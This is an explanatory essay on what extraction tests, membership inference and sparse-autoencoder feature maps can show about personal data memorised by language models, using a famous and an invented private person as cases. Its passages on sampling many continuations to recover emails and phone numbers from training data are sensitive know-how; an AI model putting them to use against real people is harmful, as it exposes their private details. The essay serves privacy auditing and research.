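# What feature maps of language models can and cannot show about memorised personal data

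## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information publicly available on the internet as the first of three sources of training data. Public web pages contain a great deal of personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as names, birth dates, email addresses and reports of court cases.

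*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of 155 surveyed adults in the EU expressed interest in a tool that would let them check what a model holds about them. The obvious way to check is to question the model. The other proposal is to examine its internal computation, which interpretability researchers study along with its outputs. They can display some of the internal patterns that go with a particular person, city or email address. Such a display can look a lot like a file on the person, but whether anyone can use it as one depends on what the display actually contains.

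### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Yeong's *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models* uses the example of GPT-Legal, a model whose vocabulary has 128,256 entries. A common word may be a single token, while a name like "Edward" may split into "ed" and "ward", which also appear in "edit" and "forward".

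Text comes out of the model one token at a time:

1. For each token of the input, the model looks up a list of numbers. In GPT-Legal the list is 4,096 numbers long.
2. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for every token and draws on the tokens before it, so that the list for "Street" comes to differ according to whether "Coleman" or "Wall" precedes it.
3. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.
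4. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole thing again.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token of an input. Activations change with the input, but the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns any input into output, are fixed by training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a family of models for research on memorisation. The larger size has eight billion weights in 36 layers, which is small by commercial standards.

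At step 4, a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values make the others more likely to be picked. The same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question.

### Why there is no record to look up

During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats across the whole collection. No step copies a web page into the model. The longest training runs of Wei and colleagues used 500 billion tokens, about sixty for every weight in the larger model, so any trace a page leaves is in weights that a huge number of other pages also changed.

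A customer database, by contrast, has a row for each customer, which a clerk can find by name and correct. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", and this difference can make errors harder to correct. A public figure once asked the company to correct or erase the wrong birth date that ChatGPT gave for him. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, a complaint announcement by the Vienna digital-rights group noyb, reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block outputs on certain prompts, such as those with his name.

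A language model's weights, taken together, can link a name to personal data even when the tokens in its vocabulary do not. Yeong correctly points out that the token "Coleman" has no link to the tennis player Coleman Wong or to Coleman Street in Singapore. He then concludes that what remains in a model after training has lost the quality of personal data. Lawyers and regulators dispute that as a matter of law, and his own example of memorisation is technical evidence against it. ChatGPT, without searching the web, can give the address of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, as 38 Oxley Road, which it could not do unless its weights linked the name to the address.

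In *The right of access to large language models* (2024), David Rosenthal, a Zurich lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, compares a model to a photograph of a printed page saved as a JPEG file. Someone reading the pixel data would not find any letters or be able to tell exactly which pixels belong to one, but anyone who views the image can see the text. He concludes that no particular weights belong to a particular person. A great many weights act together whenever the model produces a statement about someone, and most of them also contribute to other outputs.

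### What "association" means

The weights hold associations. An association here is a link, set by training, that makes one thing more probable in the output when another is in the input. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) writes such links as triples of a person, a property and a value, for example (Donald Trump, date of birth, 14 June 1946).

Donald Trump's birth date is the standard example in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). When asked when Trump was born, a common model outputs 14 June 1946, and when asked who was born on that date, it outputs Donald Trump. The name, the word "born" and the date occurred together so often in the training text that each makes the others likely. But when asked who was born in June 1946, without the day, the model sometimes names Trump and sometimes other people, not all of whom were born in that month, although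 the question could easily be answered from a table of birthdays.

Associations also vary in strength. VISCHER asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, in German, for the birthday of the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The model gave 9 October 1987 at temperature 0, 14 October at 0.5 and 3 October at 1.0. A slightly different wording produced 11 October. The month and year stayed the same while the day changed, which suggests a firm association with October 1987 but not with any one day. When asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October with fairly high probability. So the association attaches to a string of tokens, and two forms of one man's name can have different associations.

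VISCHER treats a stable answer as a sign that the model contains the fact, but it is not a very strong sign. Staufer and colleagues asked eight models about 100 names they had made up by recombining real ones. Some models gave stable, high-confidence answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a telephone number, even though the people did not exist.

Researchers mostly look for associations inside a model by studying features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a fixed pattern across those numbers, that tends to be active when a certain concept is present. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for San Francisco and one for the chemist Rosalind Franklin. It used a form of dictionary learning, which today is usually done with a small auxiliary network called a sparse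 autoencoder.

### Four questions that get run together

"What does the model have on me?" is really several questions:

- Was the data in the training set?
- Is it memorised? That is, has the model encoded it so that someone can recover this specific item of training data, beyond what general patterns or hints in the prompt would yield?
- Where in the model does it lie?
- What will the model output for a given input?

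For Trump's birth date, three of the four questions are easy to answer. Staufer and colleagues calculate that a guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, so a model that reliably gives the correct date was almost certainly trained on it and memorised it. Anyone can see what the model outputs by asking it. Only the date's location in the model is hard to establish. VISCHER reports that the French data protection authority has acknowledged that identifying the weights that relate to a specific person does not yet appear possible. For most people and most facts, the answers to the other three questions also differ from one another.

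A model can be trained on personal data without memorising it. Wei and colleagues invented biographies, with birthdays, email addresses and identification numbers, and planted each one in their models' training text between zero and 256 times. In one set of runs, they planted the biographies only during a particular stretch of training. When that stretch was the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, because later training had overwritten them. By their own account, their tests set a lower bound on memorisation, so a better test might still find some. A person therefore cannot learn what a model retains from a list of its training sources, even a complete one.

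A language model can output a correct email address that was not in its training text. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models whose training text is public, so they could check what it contained. They collected 16,826 samples from outside that text and removed every email address that also occurred in it. The models still completed some of the remaining addresses correctly, and did so more often when the prompt contained more of the address, for instance in the person's name. At every level of overlap between prompt and address, the success rate was almost the same as for addresses from the training text, and successes were rare in both groups. Roughly 80% of the addresses that the models produced from a name were at Gmail, and most followed common patterns such as first name, dot, last name, so they could be guessed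 without having been memorised.

Less exact attributes are even easier to get from a model. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) found that GPT-4o gave 11 of 50 attributes, including gender and languages spoken, with at least 60% accuracy for ordinary EU residents. The model may infer much of this from the name itself. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background got correct answers 50.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the others.

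A language model can output invented claims about a real person. In its complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority, noyb (2025) reproduces ChatGPT's answer to the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" Holmen is a private citizen whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. The answer falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, but it correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he has.

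The evidence is too weak to prove that the model got the correct details from memorised information about Holmen. The Decoder notes that noyb released only one screenshot of the conversation, in which Holmen had already asked about his brother, and that its own reporters could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Trondheim is also one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian. OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. That would not excuse the answer, but it matters to investigators because a new version may have new weights, and a finding about one version may not hold for the other.

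Inventions of this kind are an expected result of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also derive a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, which no pattern helps to predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

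The answers can also differ because a model may have memorised an item but not output it in response to a particular question, which may be the most awkward difference for an audit. When the training text contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger Hubble model of Wei and colleagues supplied a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It succeeded considerably less often when the prompt contained only the name. A blank answer to "What do you know about me?" is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not memorised anything about the person asking.

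### The claim of July 2024

If outputs leave this much open, looking inside the model is a natural next step. VISCHER considered and rejected this idea on 30 July 2024. Rosenthal wrote that methods such as Anthropic's can make the associations in a model partly visible, but cannot provide information about what personal data the model memorised in training, or exactly which personal data it contains or will produce in response to a certain input. He added, "This may change in the future".

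This was a fair description of mid-2024, and Anthropic had conceded much of it. Its researchers wrote that the features they had found were a small subset of the concepts in the model, that a full set would be prohibitively expensive to compute, and that finding a representation does not explain how the model uses it. A feature for Rosalind Franklin shows that something in the model responds to her, but it does not give her date of birth.

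The claim has two parts, and one could be false even if the other is true. To refute the part about memorisation, a method would have to distinguish a memorised answer from a lucky guess for a single item about a single person. To refute the part about output, a method would have to predict correctly, from the inside of the model, what it will produce for inputs nobody has tried. VISCHER also sets a stricter condition for answering an access request from the inside of the model, which is that the interplay of the weights around a person should become visible in a form that means something to that person. A method could pass either technical test without meeting this condition.

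### A famous person and a private one

Two people will serve as test cases. The first is Donald Trump. His date of birth is public and appears very often in the training text, and models give it reliably, so he should be the easiest case for finding personal data by looking inside a model.

The second example is invented. Tamsin Verhoeck is a physiotherapist in Ghent whose name appears on about forty web pages: her clinic's staff list, the results of a running club, a school newsletter, and a local news item about a planning objection. Her work email address is her first initial and surname at the clinic's domain. Her mobile number is on two of the pages, and her date of birth is on one old list of race entrants.

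It is hard to predict what a model would have memorised about her. The forty pages about Verhoeck are not directly comparable to the 16 copies in the Hubble experiment, because those were copies of one text, and each fact about her appears on far fewer than forty pages. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one fact from a document and not another, and that memorisation weakens as the training text grows. Their largest training set was 500 billion tokens, while the Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion. If a model produced her mobile number, that would be strong evidence of memorisation, because the number cannot be guessed. Her email address would be very weak evidence, since it can be guessed from her name.

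Most people are closer to Verhoeck than to Trump. When David Rosenthal asked GPT-4o about his own name, it named an American film director, and adding "Zurich", "lawyer" or "data protection" did not bring him up. VISCHER expects negative answers like this to be typical. They show what the model outputs for those prompts, but not whether Rosenthal's writing was in the training set or whether another prompt would recover it.

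## Testing what the model outputs about a person

Anyone who wants to find Tamsin Verhoeck's mobile number inside a model has to start with the model's outputs. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on her name and claims that it carries the number. Nobody can check this claim without knowing whether the model memorised the number. If the researcher cannot extract the number, the method may be bad, or the model may not have memorised it. Researchers therefore need to test a method for looking inside a model on items that the model has certainly memorised and on items that it certainly has not.

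Researchers find memorised items by extraction, which means getting a model to output an item of its training data. When a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, its weights must encode that passage, because the model has no other source for it. A failed extraction proves much less, since another prompt might have worked.

### Items with a known answer

Test items are easiest to find when a model's training text is public. Pythia, a family of research models, was trained on an open collection called the Pile, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. A researcher can look up a passage in the Pile and then try to extract it from a Pythia model.

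Planted records, such as the invented biographies in the Hubble models' training data, give researchers more control. An older version is the canary, a unique sequence that a researcher inserts into the training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used canaries in 2019. Carlini's team sorted all the candidate sequences by the probability the model assigned them and noted the rank of the true one. If the canary is a random six-digit code, there are a million candidates, and a model that never learned the code would rank it first about once in a million trials.

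Because the researcher made the record up, no other web page contains it and nobody can guess it from general knowledge. But planting a record requires control over the training, so researchers cannot do it in a finished commercial model. A record repeated in identical copies may also be easier to memorise than a number that appears on two different pages, as Verhoeck's does.

Researchers use invented people, or text written after the training data was collected, as items that a model cannot have memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama models, whose training data ended in July 2024, on four books published in 2025. They also tested Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 still output a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years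 in Power*, but these were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, that the model had very likely learned from other websites. Similarly, the training data of a model trained without the clinic's staff list may still have included another page with Verhoeck's number.

### From a yes or no to a probability

In the standard extraction test, the researcher splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. The program always picks the most probable token, so one run is enough.

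Hayes and colleagues give an example of text that the standard test marked as not extractable, even though the model could output it. The suffix was 50 tokens long. The correct token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions, but only the second most probable at the 37th. The program picked the most probable token there, and the rest of the output drifted away from the training text. When the program instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries.

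A better measure is the probability of the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

p₁ is the probability of the suffix's first token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the correct first token, and so on up to pₖ for the last token. The product quickly becomes tiny, so programs add the logarithms of these probabilities (the log-probabilities) instead. A single pass of the text through the model gives all of them, so the researcher does not have to generate any text.

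The product falls quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a suffix of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.5%, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003%. A long text therefore has a noticeable probability only if the model gives almost every token a probability close to 100%. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

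From p it is easy to work out what repeated attempts would yield. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.001 probability of outputting the text on each attempt, the probability that it never does so in 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one hit is therefore about 63%. A thousand attempts produce one hit on average, but some runs contain two or three hits, and more than a third contain none. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the text at least once needs 2,995 attempts.

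Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling a thousand continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. They then applied it to 10,000 Enron emails. The standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, but with enough sampling the figure rose to about 9%. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were about 3% and 16%. A small Pythia model leaked more than a similar model called GPT-Neo under the standard test, but less under repeated sampling.

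With so many attempts, some hits might be luck. To check, the researchers ran the same test on emails from a 2007 spam collection that the model had not seen. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

Personal data is harder to judge than a 50-token passage because most items are short. What counts as a high probability depends on how easy the item is to guess:

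- A Belgian mobile number has eight digits after the opening 04, so a blind guess is right about once in 100 million. If a model gave Verhoeck's number a probability of 0.001 after her name, that would be 100,000 times the chance rate.
- At odds of 1 in 35,000 per guess, a thousand blind guesses at a full date of birth have a 2.8% chance of including the right one, so a single hit in a long run of samples is weak evidence.
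- For gender, a probability of 50% means nothing at all.

A tester should compare how probable a person's number is after her name with how probable it is after other people's names, and with how probable other numbers are after her name. If her number is clearly more probable than other numbers only after her own name, the model links the two.

The link is not necessarily a practical danger, because a stranger who gets a thousand different numbers from a model does not know which one is Verhoeck's. However, people can often verify phone and credit card numbers by other means, as Hayes and colleagues point out. They deliberately set no general limit on acceptable risk, since a probability that is harmless for a stock phrase may be too high for someone's personal details.

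### How far the procedure decides the answer

The study by Cooper and colleagues is about copyright, but it is the best demonstration of how much an extraction result depends on how it is measured. They tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. They divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every ten characters. For each window, they used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, and computed p. They then calculated what share of the book lay inside at least one extractable suffix.

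The share depends on the probability threshold for counting a suffix as extractable. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Llama 3.1 70B, it is 91% at a threshold of 1%, 75% at 10%, and 43% at 50%.

The length of the prefix can matter even more. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from this model with prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800 tokens. In a novel from 2025, however, no suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold at any prefix length.

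A low average in a developer's report is also weak evidence about any one book, and the same must hold for any one person. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contains these books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the share memorised was below 0.4% in every model at every threshold compared.

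Cooper and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, and the controls support this. But their study does not justify using the longest possible prefix when testing for personal data. A longer passage from a novel rarely reveals the next sentence, whereas the text before an email address very often contains the name the address is based on.

### Hints in the prompt

Luo and colleagues studied three multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights, all trained on a public collection of web text. They gathered names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from that collection. They kept only passages that named exactly one person, to be sure whose data it was.

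They measured the hint in a prompt by its overlap with the target, which is the length of the longest string of characters that both contain, divided by the length of the target. An overlap of 0 means that the two share no characters, and 1 means that the prompt contains the whole target. If the target is "tverhoeck", the part of Verhoeck's email address before the @ sign, a prompt with her surname contains eight of the nine characters, so the overlap is 0.89. If the target is her mobile number, the same prompt has an overlap of 0.

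In the first test, the models received the 100 tokens that came before the email address or phone number in the training text. The largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, or 1.08%, and 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%. For email addresses, the average overlap was 0.90 among the correct completions and 0.50 among the failures. For phone numbers, it was 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses was almost zero. Correct phone numbers appeared only when the overlap was high. Many of these prompts contained a fax number or another extension that differed from the target by a digit or two.

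Next, they gave the models a person's name, sometimes with a further detail, and asked for the missing item. Correct answers were even rarer and depended heavily on the wording. With the largest model, the best of six versions of the request produced 55 correct email addresses and the worst produced nine. Only three of the addresses this model gave in response to a name were among those it had also completed from the original text. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and the digits of each were also part of the person's email address. For languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin letters.

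In the last extraction test, the prompts asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo and colleagues report these as rates of 0.29% and 0.28%, which they consider negligible. The phone numbers are harder to dismiss than the other results because the prompt contained no hint. But at a rate of 0.28%, the model must have written roughly 740,000 numbers. Some of them would match a real number by luck, and the rate alone does not show how many did.

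Nearly all the apparent leakage in response to targeted prompts thus occurred when the prompts contained strong hints. This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated memorisation by counting every correct email address as memorised, but weaker evidence that models memorise little personal data. The models in the study are small by current standards, and Hayes and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues found that larger models memorise more. The Hubble models also memorised planted biographies that appeared often enough in their training data.

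A positive result is convincing only if the overlap is low, but a model may well have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. Verhoeck's mobile number is therefore a better test item than her work email, which is easier to guess.

Hints also affect the probability measure. Luo and colleagues found that the log-probability of an address or number rose steadily with the overlap, in almost the same way for items inside and outside the training text. A high p is therefore evidence of memorisation only when the prompt does not give the answer away.

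### What models associate with people's names

The studies so far start from known training text. Staufer and Morehouse instead had people test a model on themselves. After surveying 155 EU residents, they had 303 other people from 19 EU countries use a browser tool to test GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three of 50 attributes, entered the true answers, and judged whether the model's guesses were correct. Participants knew the truth about themselves but usually not what was in the training data.

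The top guess was right 45% of the time, but this average hides enormous differences between attributes.

| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top guess correct | Participants who said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
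| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The attributes at the top have few possible values, and some can be guessed from a person's name. The model did badly on the attributes where a correct answer would have been informative. It did much better for 100 famous people. At least 83% of the dates of birth that GPT-4o selected for them counted as correct, although the scoring also accepted very similar answers.

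Across all attributes, the guesses were right for 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, and for 32.2% of the others. Staufer and Morehouse interpret the gap as evidence that the model does more than infer details from names. They may be right, but the table suggests that gender explains at least part of the gap. Gender is easy to guess and usually visible online, so it raises the figure for visible details whether or not the model learned anything about the person. Occupation is a better test, because it is often online and hard to guess. Of the 30 participants who chose it, 25 said it was online, and the model was right for two of the 30.

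The prompts could also give away most of the answer. Commercial chat services do not let a tester measure the probability of an arbitrary sentence, so the tool gave GPT-4o sentences that stopped two characters into the answer and had it complete the last word. Some sentences contained the first two characters of the true answer, such as "fe" for someone whose gender is female, and the rest contained random ones.

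One of Staufer and Morehouse's main arguments is that the model was often right about blue eyes as well as brown ones, which would not happen if it always guessed the most common colour. But their random letter pairs always included a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could appear only when they came from the true answer. The tool compares each score with the score for an unnamed person, which should remove some of this effect. However, Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that this comparison cannot show whether an association comes from data about the individual or from many similar cases.

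### Why a correct guess is not proof of memorisation

One of the 50 attributes was the number of people the participant had killed. Eight participants tested it, and the model was right for seven of them. These correct answers do not show that the model had memorised records about them, because zero is the right answer for almost everyone. The same reasoning applies, less obviously, to native language or hair colour.

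In their follow-up paper, Staufer and colleagues list four ways a model can arrive at a correct answer. It may have memorised a specific record, inferred the attribute from cues such as the name, combined several indirect clues in its training data, or given the answer that is true of most people. The output looks the same in each case, so they asked participants whether the information was online. Their replies are also weak evidence, because people do not know everything that is online about them and a model does not memorise every page in its training set.

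They describe nine problems with such audits, several of which would affect a test on Verhoeck. A name may belong to more than one person or resemble a famous one, and the model may attach the wrong person's details to it. Adding "physiotherapist in Ghent" would help to single her out, but it would also give the model more to guess from. Many attributes have several true values or change over time, so the model may answer with an old employer that it memorised but that is no longer correct. The prompts were in English, which may work less well for Verhoeck, whose forty pages are probably mostly in Dutch.

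The choice of attributes is also a problem. In the survey, people worried most about their phone number, residence and medical conditions. But when participants could choose what to test, fewer than 3% picked a phone number and fewer than 3% picked a medical condition. Four failed guesses at phone numbers are far too few to show that GPT-4o holds no phone numbers.

Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a correct number may come from a page the program has just opened rather than from the model's weights. A test of memorisation has to run with search switched off.

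The audit is still useful for showing that a model consistently attaches a claim to someone's name, since a false or unwelcome claim can do harm wherever it came from. But it cannot supply the memorised items a researcher needs to check a feature, except where the answer is very hard to guess.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods rely on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. They score the text, often correcting for how predictable it is anyway, and count it as training data if the score exceeds a threshold. This seems well suited to someone like Verhoeck, since the model does not have to reproduce anything.

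In practice, methods for telling whether a passage was in the training text work badly on the large body of text used in a model's main training. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, some from the training text and some from outside it. They report how often a random passage from the training text scores higher than a random passage from outside. Random guessing would score 50%, and their version of the measure cannot fall below that. The results were between 50% and 60%, with an average of 52.5% for English.

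Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* why better figures in earlier studies were often misleading. If the texts in the training set differ in date or topic from those outside it, a method can separate the two groups by that difference and appear to have detected training. They also note that a model typically sees each text only once in its main training, which leaves little trace to detect. The right threshold depends on the model and the kind of text, so one that works on news articles may produce many false alarms on staff lists.

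One paper describes a hypothetical court case in which a prosecutor suspects that a text was used to train a model but can only query the model, and the judge cannot see the training data. A person who suspects that a model was trained on her data is in much the same position as the prosecutor. To test whether a developer could escape detection by rewording texts before training, the researchers further trained one version of Llama 3.2 on texts from sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv, and other versions on paraphrases of those texts. They then ran nine membership inference methods using the original wording. The methods detected some signal when the model had been trained on the original texts, but did much worse when it had been trained on paraphrases with the same meaning. The conditions favoured detection, because the models went through the texts three times.

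The paper concludes that membership inference is not sufficient evidence on its own. It is even weaker evidence for personal data, because text can be reworded without anyone trying to disguise it. The model may have been trained on another site's rewording of the news item about Verhoeck's planning objection, and a test with the original article could miss this. Even a correct positive result would show only that the article was in the training data, not that the model memorised her name or her objection. The same limit applies to attempts to find a clearer membership signal in the model's activations.

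## Building and displaying a dictionary of features

Researchers can use output tests to find items that a model has certainly memorised, but not to learn how the model gets from a name to a phone number. To study that, they examine the model's activations, and the natural place to start is the neuron. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes a list of thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. Each position in the list is a neuron. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could find the neuron for Ghent or Donald Trump and see which texts activated it.

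*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. A member of the team scored a sample of neurons by how well he could explain them, and the median score was 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

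### Superposition

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example with three neurons, none of which has a meaning on its own: 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread.

The code fails when a cat and a chair appear together, because all three neurons are then active, just as they would be for a cat and some bread. It therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. This is true of most text, since most concepts, such as cats or Ghent, appear in very few sentences.

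In a real model, a combination of neurons is a direction in the space of possible activations. If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. Concepts represented by these almost perpendicular directions interfere with one another only slightly.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The training text has four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average training loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on in both A and B,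 the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a finished model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the following version, here in slightly simplified notation.

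The encoder computes a value for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

- x is the activation, a list of D numbers.
- eᵢ is the list of D encoder weights for feature i. The dot means that the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.
- aᵢ is a single number, the bias, which raises or lowers the point at which the feature becomes active.
- ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, so that the feature is simply off.

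The decoder adds the features back together:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

- x̂ is the rebuilt activation.
- F is the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than D.
- dᵢ is the direction of feature i, again a list of D numbers.
- b is a fixed list that the decoder adds every time.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

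loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The bars denote the length of the arrow that a list of numbers describes. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalises active features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long.

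Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People work out what a feature means afterwards.

### A toy example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features:

- sport, with direction (1, 0)
- medicine, with direction (−0.6, 0.8)
- Belgium, with direction (−0.6, −0.8)

All three directions have length 1. The encoder weights are the same as the directions, the biases are zero, and λ is 1.

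At the word "physiotherapist", the model computes the activation (−3, 4). The encoder computes −3 for sport, 5 for medicine and −1.4 for Belgium. ReLU turns the negative results into zero, so only medicine remains active. The decoder computes 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), which matches the original activation exactly, and the loss is 0 + 5 = 5.

The same activation is also exactly 6 × sport + 10 × medicine + 5 × Belgium. Infinitely many combinations of the three directions give this activation, because it consists of only two numbers. Without the penalty, training would not favour any of them. The penalty is 21 for this combination and 5 for the simpler description, so training favours the simpler one.

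The penalty also causes training to push feature values below their true level. With a bias of −0.5, the encoder would give medicine a value of 4.5, and the decoder would produce (−2.7, 3.6). The squared error would be 0.25 and the total loss 4.75, which is lower than 5. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their dictionaries.

Now suppose the text is about a Belgian clinic, and the model adds medicine and Belgium at a strength of 5 each. The activation is (−6, 0). With zero biases, the encoder computes 3.6 for each of the two features, and the decoder produces only (−4.32, 0). The missing (−1.68, 0) is the reconstruction residual. It arises here because the model fits three concepts into two numbers, so the directions for medicine and Belgium interfere with each other.

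### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found features that were far easier to explain than neurons. The median feature scored 12 on a scale where the median neuron scored 0. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and published the results in May 2024. The feature maps that most of the public saw came from this work. Anthropic described them at the time as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states.

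Three dictionaries were trained on activations from the middle of the model. These activations came from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features remaining | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
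| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. By this test, about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were working. A feature for something extremely rare could count as dead, although most dead features are probably failures of training.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The residual, which held up to 35% of the variance, may also carry information about a person.

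Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could look at the features Anthropic published but could not run their own text through the model. Since then, dictionaries for downloadable models have become common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, among others. Anyone with enough computing power can run a name through one of these models and use its dictionary to see which features become active.

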